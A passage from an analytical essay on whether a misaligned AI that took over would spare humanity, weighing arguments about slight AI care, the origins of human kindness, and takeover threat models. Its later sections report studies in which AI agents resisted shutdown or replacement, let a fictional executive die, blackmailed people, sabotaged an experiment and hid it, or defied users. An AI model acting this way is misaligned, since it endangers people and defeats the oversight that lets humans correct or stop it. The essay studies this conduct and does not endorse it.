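where x is what it spends on humans, y is what it spends on everything else, W is its total wealth and a is the weight it gives to humans. It does best when an extra unit adds equally to both sides, so that a/x = (1 − a)/y, and this gives x = aW. It spends the same fraction on people however rich it becomes, and it can afford a month's delay as long as a is at least one in 60 billion. For this AI the size of the universe does help, because the same share buys more.

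*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) bears on which kind of agent is more likely. The paper, from Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might change after superintelligence, compares the two kinds of preference in future people. In one example, a single ruler with $100 trillion wants basic necessities, simulated copies of themselves, and a good that everyone values. Necessities have diminishing returns, while the other two have linear returns. The ruler spends $400 on necessities, the rest on copies, and nothing on the shared good, despite caring about it.

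People today behave more like the fixed-share agent. Forethought notes that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others rarely shift money between charity and their private wants. We can model a person as two sub-agents with different concerns who bargain over the budget. An AI with a jumble of drives might set its priorities in a similar way.

But Forethought expects very rich agents to spend most of their wealth on whatever they value linearly, because they soon have all they can use of everything else. Keeping the eight billion existing people alive might still be one of the wants that an AI satisfies early, like the ruler's $400 of necessities, before it spends the rest of its wealth on galaxies. For that to happen, the AI would have to value their survival more than a quarter of a galaxy at the start.

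Greenblatt replied to the peaches example that he means a different kind of caring. He agrees that an AI could prefer to preserve the Earth but prefer other uses of the resources even more. He calls this a slight preference, and distinguishes it from slight care, which would lead the AI to make small sacrifices in the decisions it actually faces. Such an AI would still give up a billionth of its wealth after learning that it was far richer than it had thought. He concedes that an AI concerned purely with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the creatures who were using the matter first. But he thinks that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter was not persuaded, and thought that caring in proportion to wealth fits humans and committees of sub-agents but not AIs produced by reinforcement learning.

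This reply makes Greenblatt's position consistent, but if slight care just means that an AI is willing to give up a billionth of its resources, then slight care is enough almost by definition. We then can't infer how likely an AI is to care slightly from how little it would have to give up. The amount does matter for an AI that divides its resources among the things it cares about. It may also matter for one that follows something more like a rule. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs might come to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. An AI like that wouldn't want to create more humans, but it would leave existing ones alone, much as most people leave their neighbours alone without calculating what they could gain by harming them. If sparing humans took few resources, the AI would at least have little temptation to make an exception.

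Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss from delay is the one that matters. He points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised a civilisation's chance of success by even one part in five billion. Even an agent with linear preferences can agree, because a better chance of success applies to all 20 billion galaxies at once. Saving eight billion people is a benefit of fixed size that doesn't grow with the number of galaxies, so Ord's argument doesn't settle the question in favour of shares.

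Even so, an AI with linear preferences would accept a month's delay if keeping humans raised its chance of success by one part in 60 billion, perhaps because it might learn something from them or because some outside party might reward it. It would also kill them if leaving them alive reduced its chances by that much. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it well below one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources for security. To a linear AI, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would be sixty times as bad as the month's delay. A serious inconvenience would presumably be much less bad than losing everything, but the remaining risk from humans could still matter more to such an AI than the time it took to save them.

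### Impatience and neglect

These calculations all assume that the AI is indifferent to when it gets its resources. If it values them less the longer it has to wait, it gives up far more by sparing people. At a discount rate of just 1% a year, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 1,200 of the value it expects, which is 50 million times Ord's figure. Greenblatt accepts that slight care may not be enough to save people if a month's delay loses the AI much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of about 0.001% a year would produce a loss of one part in a million, and that rate is far below any that people use for their own plans. Competition between AIs could give even patient ones a similar reason to hurry.

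An impatient AI would also have little use for distant galaxies. Ord calculates that reaching half of the accessible ones would take 30 billion years even at the speed of light. Such an AI would care mostly about what is nearby and available soon, and the Earth is a much larger part of that. One commenter noted that humans would take up the largest share of an AI's attention and computing power at the beginning, when it has least to spare. The gap in the solar collectors would still let through only half a billionth of the Sun's output, so an impatient AI might tolerate people in shelters if it could house them without delaying anything else. That might be difficult in the first few months, when it would have other uses for every robot.

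Greenblatt offers one reason to give impatient AIs less weight. An AI that heavily discounts the future has less to gain from a takeover, particularly if much of the value would be gone by the time it won, and more reason to accept a deal from humans now. The AIs that do take over should therefore be more patient than AIs in general. The argument seems sound, but this effect would have to be very strong if a discount rate of a thousandth of a per cent is already too high.

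An AI might also be patient and know that it cares slightly about people, yet never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities that would take few resources but are unrelated to their other work. A company may drain a pond near its new warehouse even though all its staff would happily pay a dollar to save it, because nobody's job includes thinking about the pond. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely for an AI, since an AI running a vast industrial expansion may handle minor tasks better than any human organisation.

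The commenter who wrote about peaches suggested another way a weak preference could disappear. An AI might usually pick the option it values most but sometimes pick a lesser one, with a probability that falls exponentially as the difference in value grows. If such an AI would save the Earth 5% of the time when one choice decides the matter, it would succeed only about once in ten trillion attempts when saving the Earth takes ten choices in a row, each with the same 5% chance. Moving eight billion people into shelters would take many choices. An AI that had settled on the plan and stuck to it wouldn't have this problem, but the example shows why an AI's answer to a quick question about saving humans could be a poor guide to what it would do over a long project.

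Another commenter argued that even thinking about humans would be too much work for the AI. Every plan would have to allow for them, which would rule out some simplifications, and working out how much sunlight to leave them might take more effort than the sunlight was worth. This argument is most plausible while people are still spread across the planet where the AI is building. Once they were in shelters, or had a star of their own, an AI planning its expansion into other galaxies could leave them out of nearly all its calculations.

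## Does human kindness give reason to expect any in an AI?

Christiano's main reason for thinking that an AI might care slightly about people is that people care slightly about creatures that have no power over them. He made this argument in comments under another of Soares's posts, using "kindness" to mean only respect for what existing weak agents want. Soares called this "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word implied too much else. In this sense, a farmer is being kind if he leaves a gate open because his cows like the shade on the other side, but not if he keeps cows because they look pretty in a field.

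### Christiano's argument

We can set the argument out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Humans give some weight to the wishes of powerless creatures. Christiano thinks we collectively spend much more than a millionth of our resources on this.
2. Messy processes such as evolution and AI training produce minds with many different preferences. The more separate parts a mind's preferences have, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind.
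3. A tiny amount of kindness is so small a handicap that selection hardly acts against it.
4. So nobody should be confident that an AI will have none.

Christiano was answering people who, as he understood them, were about 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. A trillionth is a million times smaller than his lower limit for the share given by humans, the only intelligent minds we have observed.

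Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that people can be kind to the weak. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described a person trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens with repugnant customs, and he accepted that someone nice would not simply slaughter them all while escaping. Soares is more doubtful, because he thinks people who helped weaker creatures would also want to reshape them.

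The second premise depends on two numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a mind's preferences consist of N equal and unrelated parts, each with a chance p of being kind. The chance that at least one part is kind is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

If an AI's mind has a million parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63%. A single kind part would direct a millionth of the AI's resources to kindness, which is far more than slight care requires. With only ten thousand parts and the same odds for each, the chance falls to 1%. The parts may also be related. If training gave the mind no way to form kind preferences, none of its parts would be kind, however many it had.

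One reader asked why a mind with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of spite, or of pleasure in having power over others. The second premise gives no more reason to expect kindness than to expect these other motives. Christiano replied that he thought it entirely plausible for an AI to want things for humans that conflict with what humans want. He was only disputing the prediction that an AI wouldn't care about humans either way, and would therefore kill them for some trivial gain.

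Biology offers some support for the third premise. In a breeding population of 10,000 animals, natural selection can't reliably remove a trait that reduces its carriers' offspring by much less than one part in 10,000. Such a trait spreads or disappears by chance. Training has a similar limit, because it adjusts an AI's internal settings according to how much they affect its score. But selection that weak couldn't have created the trait either. Christiano accepts that selection doesn't settle the matter, and thinks that whether a mind has a little kindness depends mostly on quirks in how evolution and training build minds.

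### The accidents behind human kindness

Yudkowsky thinks the relevant quirks are unique to humans, or at least to evolved animals. He and Soares explain why in *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on their book's website.

They begin with empathy. If you see someone drop a rock on their toe, you may wince. They guess that early hominids needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are very hard to predict, but each hominid had a brain much like everyone else's. Evolution therefore produced a shortcut, in which you predict what someone else will do by running your own brain as if you were in their position. This simulation isn't fully separate from your own feelings, so you feel some of the pain you imagine the other person feeling.

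Other parts of kindness came from living in tribes. On this account, friendship is left over from the need for allies, and romantic love from human mating patterns. These feelings blurred together with family love into a general goodwill because our ancestors weren't yet clever enough to work out explicitly whom to help. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they formed large groups. These aliens might have evolved to distinguish a relative who shares 50% of their descent from one who shares 12.5%, and never have felt kinship with strangers. Aliens with ant-like family structures might not have needed a general sense of fellowship either. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from the same website, adds that our ancestors had a limited ability to deceive one another. It also calls it doubtful that kindness would reliably reappear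 if evolution started over with the same primates.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to culture. They credit Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing, with an important part in ending most slavery. The belief may have spread partly because it gave Christians a reason to send missionaries abroad. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that humanity would have come to value everyone equally without it, but they see little evidence of this in history. They add that chimpanzees are not very universalist, and that many early human societies weren't either.

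They say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, though the figure is an illustration, not an estimate. Christiano had understood Yudkowsky to put the chance of such care at perhaps 5% for aliens and about zero for machine-learned systems.

The difference arises because an AI has no toes or pain signals, so it can't begin to understand a stubbed toe by imagining its own. It has to learn about humans as something unlike itself, and it can learn to predict their pain without feeling any. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting an AI to feel that pain with expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood after studying only biological arms. Our arms need blood because of how evolution builds things, but a metal arm powered by electricity does the same work without it.

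Christiano found one argument against expecting kindness more persuasive than the others. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were still fairly stupid, and it has had little time to change them since people became clever enough to calculate their own interests. AI developers, however, keep training a system as it becomes more intelligent, so if kindness made the system do worse, training would eventually remove it. Christiano agrees, but doubts that kindness is a disadvantage in the situations AIs are trained on. Developers usually reward an AI for treating people well, though how this has affected present language models is a separate question.

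### Would a mind need all of these accidents, or only one?

Christiano counted about ten features that Yudkowsky had used to explain human kindness. He saw no argument that these features made humans unusually kind or that they had to occur together. They seemed to him to be separate influences that each added a bit of kindness.

His point matters a great deal to the arithmetic. Suppose there are ten such features, and each has an even chance of appearing in some other kind of mind. If kindness requires all ten, the chance of getting it is

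(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024.

If any one of these contingencies is enough to produce a tiny amount of kindness, the chance of getting some is 1,023/1,024. So we can't tell from a list of contingencies whether kindness is rare unless we also know how they combine.

Christiano argued that if many unrelated influences add up to produce kindness, the high and low ones partly cancel, so species should differ less in kindness than if a single fluke had produced it. With ten equal influences, the variation between species, relative to the average, is about a third of what it would be with one. He added that the ten on Yudkowsky's list were presumably the ones most relevant to humans, and that another species could have ten different ones.

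Human history gives some support to the view that kindness can arise in several ways. Jain and Buddhist teachers urged people not to harm animals centuries before Christianity, so concern for the weak didn't depend on one religion. But all of these people had human brains. One commenter mentioned that dogs can be gentle with goats and people, but dogs are social mammals that humans have bred for good temper. None of these cases shows that a mind without the biological basis for kindness could develop it through culture.

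The items on Yudkowsky's list may also not be independent. Empathy by imitation, alliances, vague feelings of kinship and moral argument all require a creature that lives among others with similar brains and roughly equal power. An AI without that history could lack most of the list at once. This seems a stronger form of the contingency argument than the length of the list, although AI training has its own influences that could replace the missing ones. Christiano mentions that AIs learn by imitating humans, who are known to be kind, and that people expect AIs to appear kind.

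Yudkowsky answers that such training tends to produce stand-ins for the trait it rewards. Evolution rewarded humans for eating energy-rich food and having children, and humans went on to invent ice cream and condoms. Similarly, an AI rewarded for kind behaviour might come to want something that accompanied kindness in training but has little to do with it elsewhere. Christiano replies that weaker pressures somehow left humans with a kindness that extends well beyond the situations that produced it. He accepts that Yudkowsky's worry could lower the chance of kindness in an AI to 50% or somewhat less, but not to about zero.

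### What can one example tell us?

Christiano thinks human kindness is evidence that an AI might be kind. This could be an example of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, where we pick a trait that humans happen to have and then expect to find it everywhere. He thinks that objection would be fair for art, because humans wonder whether an AI would like art only because humans like it. But we don't ask whether an AI would kill us because we are kind, since any species that built a powerful AI would want to know that, whether or not it was kind itself.

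A simple calculation shows how much evidence one case could provide. Suppose we start out 90% sure that kindness is rare and occurs in one kind of mind in a thousand. We give the other 10% to the possibility that it is common and occurs in half of them. We then examine one mind and find that it is kind. The odds in favour of "common" become

(0.10 × 0.5) : (0.90 × 0.001) = 0.05 : 0.0009,

or about 56 to 1. The chance that the next mind is kind rises from about 5% to about 49%. Even someone who began with a strong belief that kindness was rare should change their mind a lot after a single example.

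The calculation assumes that human and AI minds come from the same pool. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that human minds were evidence about AI minds, and an AI would otherwise have no kindness, the chance that it had any would be about 5%. To get below 1%, we would have to be about 98% sure that the human case was irrelevant. Yudkowsky thinks the processes that produce the two kinds of mind differ enough to justify that confidence, while Christiano thinks we understand both processes much too poorly to be so sure.

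The human example may also be weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests. A species probably has to cooperate on a large scale before it can build computers, so kindness might be common among species that build AIs for reasons that don't apply to the AIs themselves. Those species would observe their own kindness and might wrongly expect it in their AIs.

As Soares understood the argument, having seen kindness arise once, we might start with about a 50% chance that it would arise again. Evidence that it depends on particular features of humans could lower that to 10%, but shouldn't lower it to 0.1%, especially for incredibly weak preferences. He was still sceptical that an AI's concern would resemble human concern. But he said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and alter them, and he gave the supporting argument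 a weight of at least one in a thousand. Another commenter came to think that the chance of kindness in aliens was above 5%, but still didn't expect it in AIs. One example of kindness can make it hard to be nearly certain that it won't arise again, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 10% and 50%.

### Is caring a little as hard as caring completely?

Some people accept that AI developers probably won't give a superintelligence the right values, but hope they could give it at least a billionth of them. Yudkowsky rejected this hope in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*. He agreed that an AI would need to care only a tiny amount to spare us, but said that getting it to care that much was basically the same problem as getting it to care completely. He compared it to building a computer that usually runs an old operating system but occasionally runs Windows 11. The programmers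 would still have to write all of Windows 11, however rarely it ran.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI that has picked up some human values has different values that partly overlap with ours, rather than our full set at a low weight. If it doesn't value people getting what they want, giving its existing values more or less weight won't change that.

The comparison with Windows separates what an AI cares about from how much it cares, which people often confuse. But it assumes that an AI would spare people only if it had the whole program, meaning a complete theory of what humans would want after ideal reflection. Christiano thinks sparing them takes much less. People who try to help someone usually rely on ideas such as autonomy, and they try something else if the person objects. An AI wouldn't need a complete theory to notice that humans don't want to die.

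Nobody writes a trained AI's values line by line either. Windows 11 won't appear by accident in another program, but human kindness evolved without anyone trying to produce it. Christiano made this point against the claim that an AI can't be kind because nobody knows how to align it.

Complete care is also harder to achieve than slight care because an AI that we could trust with the whole future would have to put human welfare ahead of everything else it wanted in every important decision. An AI that spared people out of slight care could have thousands of other motives, as long as its care was roughly the right kind and none of the other motives favoured killing. Yudkowsky is right that a small amount of the wrong concern doesn't help, but getting one motive right among many still seems easier than getting all of them right.

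Yudkowsky and Soares also question whether an AI would pick up a wide range of motives. Their book includes a story about aliens that care intensely about how many stones are in their nests. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect at least one reader will carry forty-one stones indoors to prove that humans can care about anything. But they think this readiness to care about almost anything may be another human oddity, perhaps connected to peer pressure and tribal life. If so, an AI could read about freedom and kindness millions of times without wanting either.

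### What humans have done to other animals

Christiano's first premise is about behaviour, so we can check it against actual spending. A millionth of world output is about $100 million a year. The world spends more than $100 billion a year, or about a thousandth of output, on protecting nature. Much of this is meant to preserve water supplies, fisheries and pleasant scenery rather than to respect the wishes of animals. But if even one per cent of it is for the animals' own sake, that is ten times Christiano's millionth.

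On the other side, humans slaughter some 80 billion land animals a year, roughly ten for every living person. Most are chickens, and most come from factory farms, where they can do very little of what they want. One commenter objected that humans put far more resources into frustrating animals' wishes than into respecting them. A small preference for kindness in an AI wouldn't help us either if a larger preference outweighed it.

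Christiano's claim withstands this objection only because it is so modest. He says that people kill cows when it significantly helps them achieve something else, but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Giving up meat would be a large sacrifice for most people, whereas sparing humans might take an AI only a billionth of its resources. Most countries agreed to stop commercial whaling in the 1980s, when few people still needed anything from whales. Factory farming shows that human kindness is weak, which Christiano never denied, but not that people would wipe out cows to save a billionth of world output.

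Extinctions are more troubling, because many species have disappeared without anyone having a strong reason to destroy them. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used such losses to estimate the danger from AI. He chose *reference classes*, which are sets of past events that resemble the one in question, and started from how often those events ended badly. One of his classes is the arrival of a species much more intelligent than those already present. Humans are the only such species known to have caused widespread extinctions, so he also divided the human figures by the number of great ape species (eight) and primate species (about 450).

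| Species lost | Humans alone | Average per great ape species | Average per primate species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna (very large animals), soon after humans arrived | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, soon after humans arrived | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Freitas-Groff combined these with other reference classes, such as asteroids, past inventions and product recalls. His starting estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. He calls the exercise rough and warns against treating its results as final.

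Those overall figures don't assume a takeover. Gorillas and lemurs haven't driven other species extinct, but they also never took control of the planet. The first column, where the figures run from 16% to 50%, therefore seems the better guide to what an AI would do after taking over. The average size of wildlife populations has also fallen by about 69% since 1970, according to the index Freitas-Groff uses, even though conservation was already a popular cause in those decades.

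A species' chance of dying out under humans is still only a loose guide to our chance under AI. Early hunters killed large animals for food and could not have known that they were finishing off a species. Invasive animals do similar damage without intending to. Freitas-Groff cites work suggesting that each mammal predator brought to an island raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. An AI that took over would know what it was doing. Extinct animals also could not explain what they wanted, whereas Christiano's own comparison is with a weaker species that could talk to us, and whose members were debating whether the approaching humans would murder them all.

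But other humans could, and conquerors have often killed them anyway. A commenter on the debate argued that people's concern for others depends largely on whom they include in their group, and can fall to zero for everyone else. Humanity produced St Francis, who preached to animals, and Gandhi, who rejected violence even against enemies, but also Hitler. The millions of ordinary people who followed Gandhi probably started out with much the same range of views as the millions who followed Hitler. A mind with human-like values might end up almost anywhere between these extremes.

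Christiano's millionth is an average across a whole species, including its cruel and indifferent members. In a varied population, a few kind people can pay for a nature reserve even if most of their neighbours don't care. AI systems may vary much less. If one model took over and ran a billion copies of itself, the copies would probably all agree on who belongs to their group. Humans would then depend on that one judgment instead of an average, so our species' record would be less reassuring than its total spending suggests.

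Some forms of kindness also wouldn't preserve a species. One commenter who loathed factory farming, and would have spent much of their own resources to end it, said a future without chickens wouldn't bother them. An AI with the same attitude to humans might treat everyone now alive well and still let the species die out.

### Leaving people alone without liking them

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, suggested that an AI could respect existing beings without being fond of them. As a first approximation, he described this respect as strict non-intervention. The AI would treat humans and their surroundings as a closed system, set aside some resources to keep it running and otherwise leave it alone. A looser version would allow outside influences as long as they didn't corrupt the people inside.

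India's treatment of North Sentinel Island is similar. The islanders have violently refused contact, and the Indian government forbids outsiders to approach. To enforce the ban, officials only have to know where the island is and keep boats away from it. They don't need to like the islanders or understand their hopes.

Respect for boundaries avoids some of the difficulty of making an AI care in the right way. Nesov thinks preferences are a poor fit for the problem because an agent that thinks in those terms will look for ways to intervene and make things better, while respect for a boundary gives it a reason to stop. Another participant argued similarly that humans who met aliens and were afraid of ruining their lives by granting the wrong wishes could just leave them alone.

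Nesov's idea doesn't explain why an AI would respect boundaries. An AI might learn to do so from dealing with other AIs, since agents that constantly interfered with one another would struggle to get anything done. But powerful agents could follow such a rule among themselves without extending it to weaker ones. India leaves one small island alone, but humans use about half of the world's land and rarely treat an animal's territory as a border. Human behavior is therefore weaker evidence that an AI would respect boundaries than that it would occasionally be kind.

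The boundary would also have to extend beyond human bodies and homes to sunlight, air and a tolerable temperature, because an AI's industry could kill everyone without entering a city. To keep people alive, the AI would have to restrict its own industry to protect these conditions.

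## What do present language models show about AI regard for human life?

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, until it can continue almost any passage much as its author might have. That writing includes letters of condolence and propaganda for massacres, so it gives the model many examples of both concern and cruelty. Developers then train the model by reward, strengthening whatever led to good answers or finished tasks. Christiano's argument from human kindness is about AI minds in general, but experiments on language models can show what this training process has produced so far.

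### Imitation and reward

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be easy to tell from a person, and so would be a very bad imitation. They don't extend this argument to AIs that learn from reward to plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as humanlike as possible.

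A commenter objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody could, so we can't infer from history how many people would want to. That seems right, but once we assume a takeover, only the claim about extinction matters, and the same commenter was fairly confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't want human extinction. A bigger difficulty is that a language model learns to imitate all kinds of people. With the right prompt it can write as a saint or a mass murderer, so we also need to know which character it would play if it had power.

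Developers try to shape how a model treats people by rewarding answers that people judge helpful and harmless, and the resulting model mostly behaves like a considerate assistant. One participant in the kindness debate guessed that an AI built on such a model would by default be about as kind as humans, who at least build nature reserves, and that further training could make it much more or less kind.

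Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, agrees that today's language models are basically fine and attributes this mostly to their imitation of human data. He doesn't expect this to last. He thinks a new kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation will probably replace language models. Even if developers keep using pretraining, he expects reward training to keep growing until imitation has much less influence on what the AI does. He also thinks competition will favour AIs that are aggressive and willing to bend rules, because an AI working alone among people trying to trick it would need those traits.

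Someone replied that much of morality comes from culture rather than instinct, and that models already apply what they have absorbed to unfamiliar cases. Byrnes answered that innate drives, such as the wish to be like those they admire, make people want to absorb culture. In his view, an AI without those drives could know a culture thoroughly and not care about it.

An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows that reward training needn't erode a model's concern for people. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on documents about how Claude ought to behave, then on sample conversations, and finally by reward. The improvement from the documents lasted through the reward training, which improved the model's behaviour further. But the researchers rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas Byrnes worries about rewards for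 getting things done. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when rewards favour ruthlessness, and the researchers don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

### Choices between lives and other goods

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out what models value from their choices. They took 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, showed 23 models two at a time, and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the formula

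P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

matched the observed choices as closely as possible. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between two values into a probability. If the gap is as large as the combined spread, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Their preferences also rarely went round in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which happened less than 1% of the time in the largest. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the value of saving N people in each one. If two countries have the same a, a model is indifferent between N₁ lives in the first and N₂ in the second when

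a ln N₁ + b₁ = a ln N₂ + b₂, so N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a).

The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o put the value of one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives. They also put the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, larger models tended to choose against outcomes that would give AIs power by force, though there were exceptions.

Two details bear on the earlier arithmetic. The curves are logarithmic, as are the preferences of an AI that spends a fixed share of its wealth on people, so they hint at an agent that might give up a small share of its resources to spare humans. But the experiment measured the value models placed on each good separately and did not ask them to divide a budget. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later showed the same pattern of impatience that people show. If an AI were that impatient about its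 own projects, a month's delay would matter enormously to it, though choices about a thousand dollars are a poor guide to how it would plan an expansion into space.

The exchange rates attracted a lot of criticism. *Utility Engineering* didn't let models say that two outcomes were equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives in different countries equally when given a five-point scale with a neutral middle option. Without that option, it ranked the countries. Part of the original ranking may therefore come from the model consistently breaking ties in the same direction, although this wouldn't obviously explain a rate as lopsided as ten to one.

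Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models' values stay the same during a task. They put 50 outcomes to five models, either as bare questions or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and human life and self-preservation were among the least stable subjects. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

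These swings make it hard to believe any exact value that a model puts on a life. They matter less to whether an AI would spare humanity, because Christiano and Greenblatt's argument requires an AI to give up only about a billionth of its resources. If a model gave people even a thousandth of the weight it gave everything else, that would be a million times the required share. A shift by a factor of 2.47 would then make no difference, and neither would the shifts by a factor of 38 or more that occurred in about one pair in twenty, averaged across the models.

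A more damaging objection is that a model might rank outcomes without being motivated to bring them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the models that if an entry won, a sponsor would pay for some outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each entry was written for preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

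When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models had not already been doing their best work in every case. The models also did worse when winning would pay for something harmful, and judges preferred that work only 40.5% of the time. The researchers had picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so that aversion affected the models' behaviour, whereas their rankings from the forced choices didn't. To save anyone, an AI would have to act on its concern, for instance by holding back its factories for a month, so a preference that appears only when someone asks about it would not help.

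### Letting a person die to avoid replacement

Tests of what models do are therefore more informative than tests of what they say they prefer. In June 2025 Anthropic published such tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model worked as an agent, able to act on its own, at a fictional company. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was in mortal danger, and the model could stop the call for help.

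*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) reports that the models let the executive die in about 60% of runs on average. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at 94%, and only Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that stopping the alert was severe but guaranteed that the model would keep operating. In some versions of the tests, the model had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, but Salib also reports high rates of harmful behaviour in versions where the model had no assigned goal and learned that its replacement would share its aims.

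The researchers deliberately left the models few ways out, so 60% isn't an estimate of how likely a model is to kill someone in ordinary use. It's also unclear how much we can learn from the result about whether models care slightly about human life. The test set one life against the model's continued existence and all its goals. A model that would let someone die rather than lose all of that might still refuse to kill for a billionth of it, just as many people who would kill in self-defence would never kill a stranger for a dollar. The test seems more relevant to the period when humans can still switch an AI off than to later, when the AI would have nothing to fear from them.

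Later Claude models did much better on related tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes, though these did not include the test in which a person could die. They think the earlier models failed mainly because safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no practice at acting as an agent. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations, a model fell back on expectations from pretraining and treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. Science fiction has many stories in which the AI turns on people. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

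Training on thousands of examples in which an AI turned down a similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma worked just as well. In another experiment, documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though many of the stories involved nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The improvement looks more like a change in general character than a memorised answer.

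But a model can also pass the tests without such a change. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios much like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports several new kinds of failure in newer models. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment because of what it would do to a model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In another scenario, a company founder was concealing a payment from investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him deceive them in some runs, and in another it warned the investors after he had told it to stop. The researchers adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, so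 these counts don't show how often models behave like this in general.

The fraud case shows that an AI can defy the people it works for in order to protect someone else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where the model had to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, hand work to a replacement or report its own mistakes. In 26.4% of 6,944 runs, the model tried to prevent, delay or reverse what was going to happen to it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in 4% of runs and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64%.

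When models resisted, they cited their own fate in 37% of cases, their task in 30% and other people in 19%. Stated reasons can be false, but the researchers also changed the scenarios to test what affected resistance. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, rising to 54% when that memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In the scenarios where the researchers varied the consequences, replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode cut the share of runs in which a model's resistance blocked the intended outcome from 24% to 12%.

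These models were misaligned in the sense that they went against their users' decisions, but they did so for different reasons. Some acted as if they wanted to survive, and others acted as if they were looking after people. A future AI that took over to look after people would be quite unlike the indifferent AI in Soares's argument. It might be a worrying ruler, but it would have a reason to keep people alive.

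### What a corrupted model is like

Researchers can also make a well-behaved model misbehave and study the result. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained models on examples of insecure computer code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AIs should enslave humans. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated subjects is called *emergent misalignment*.

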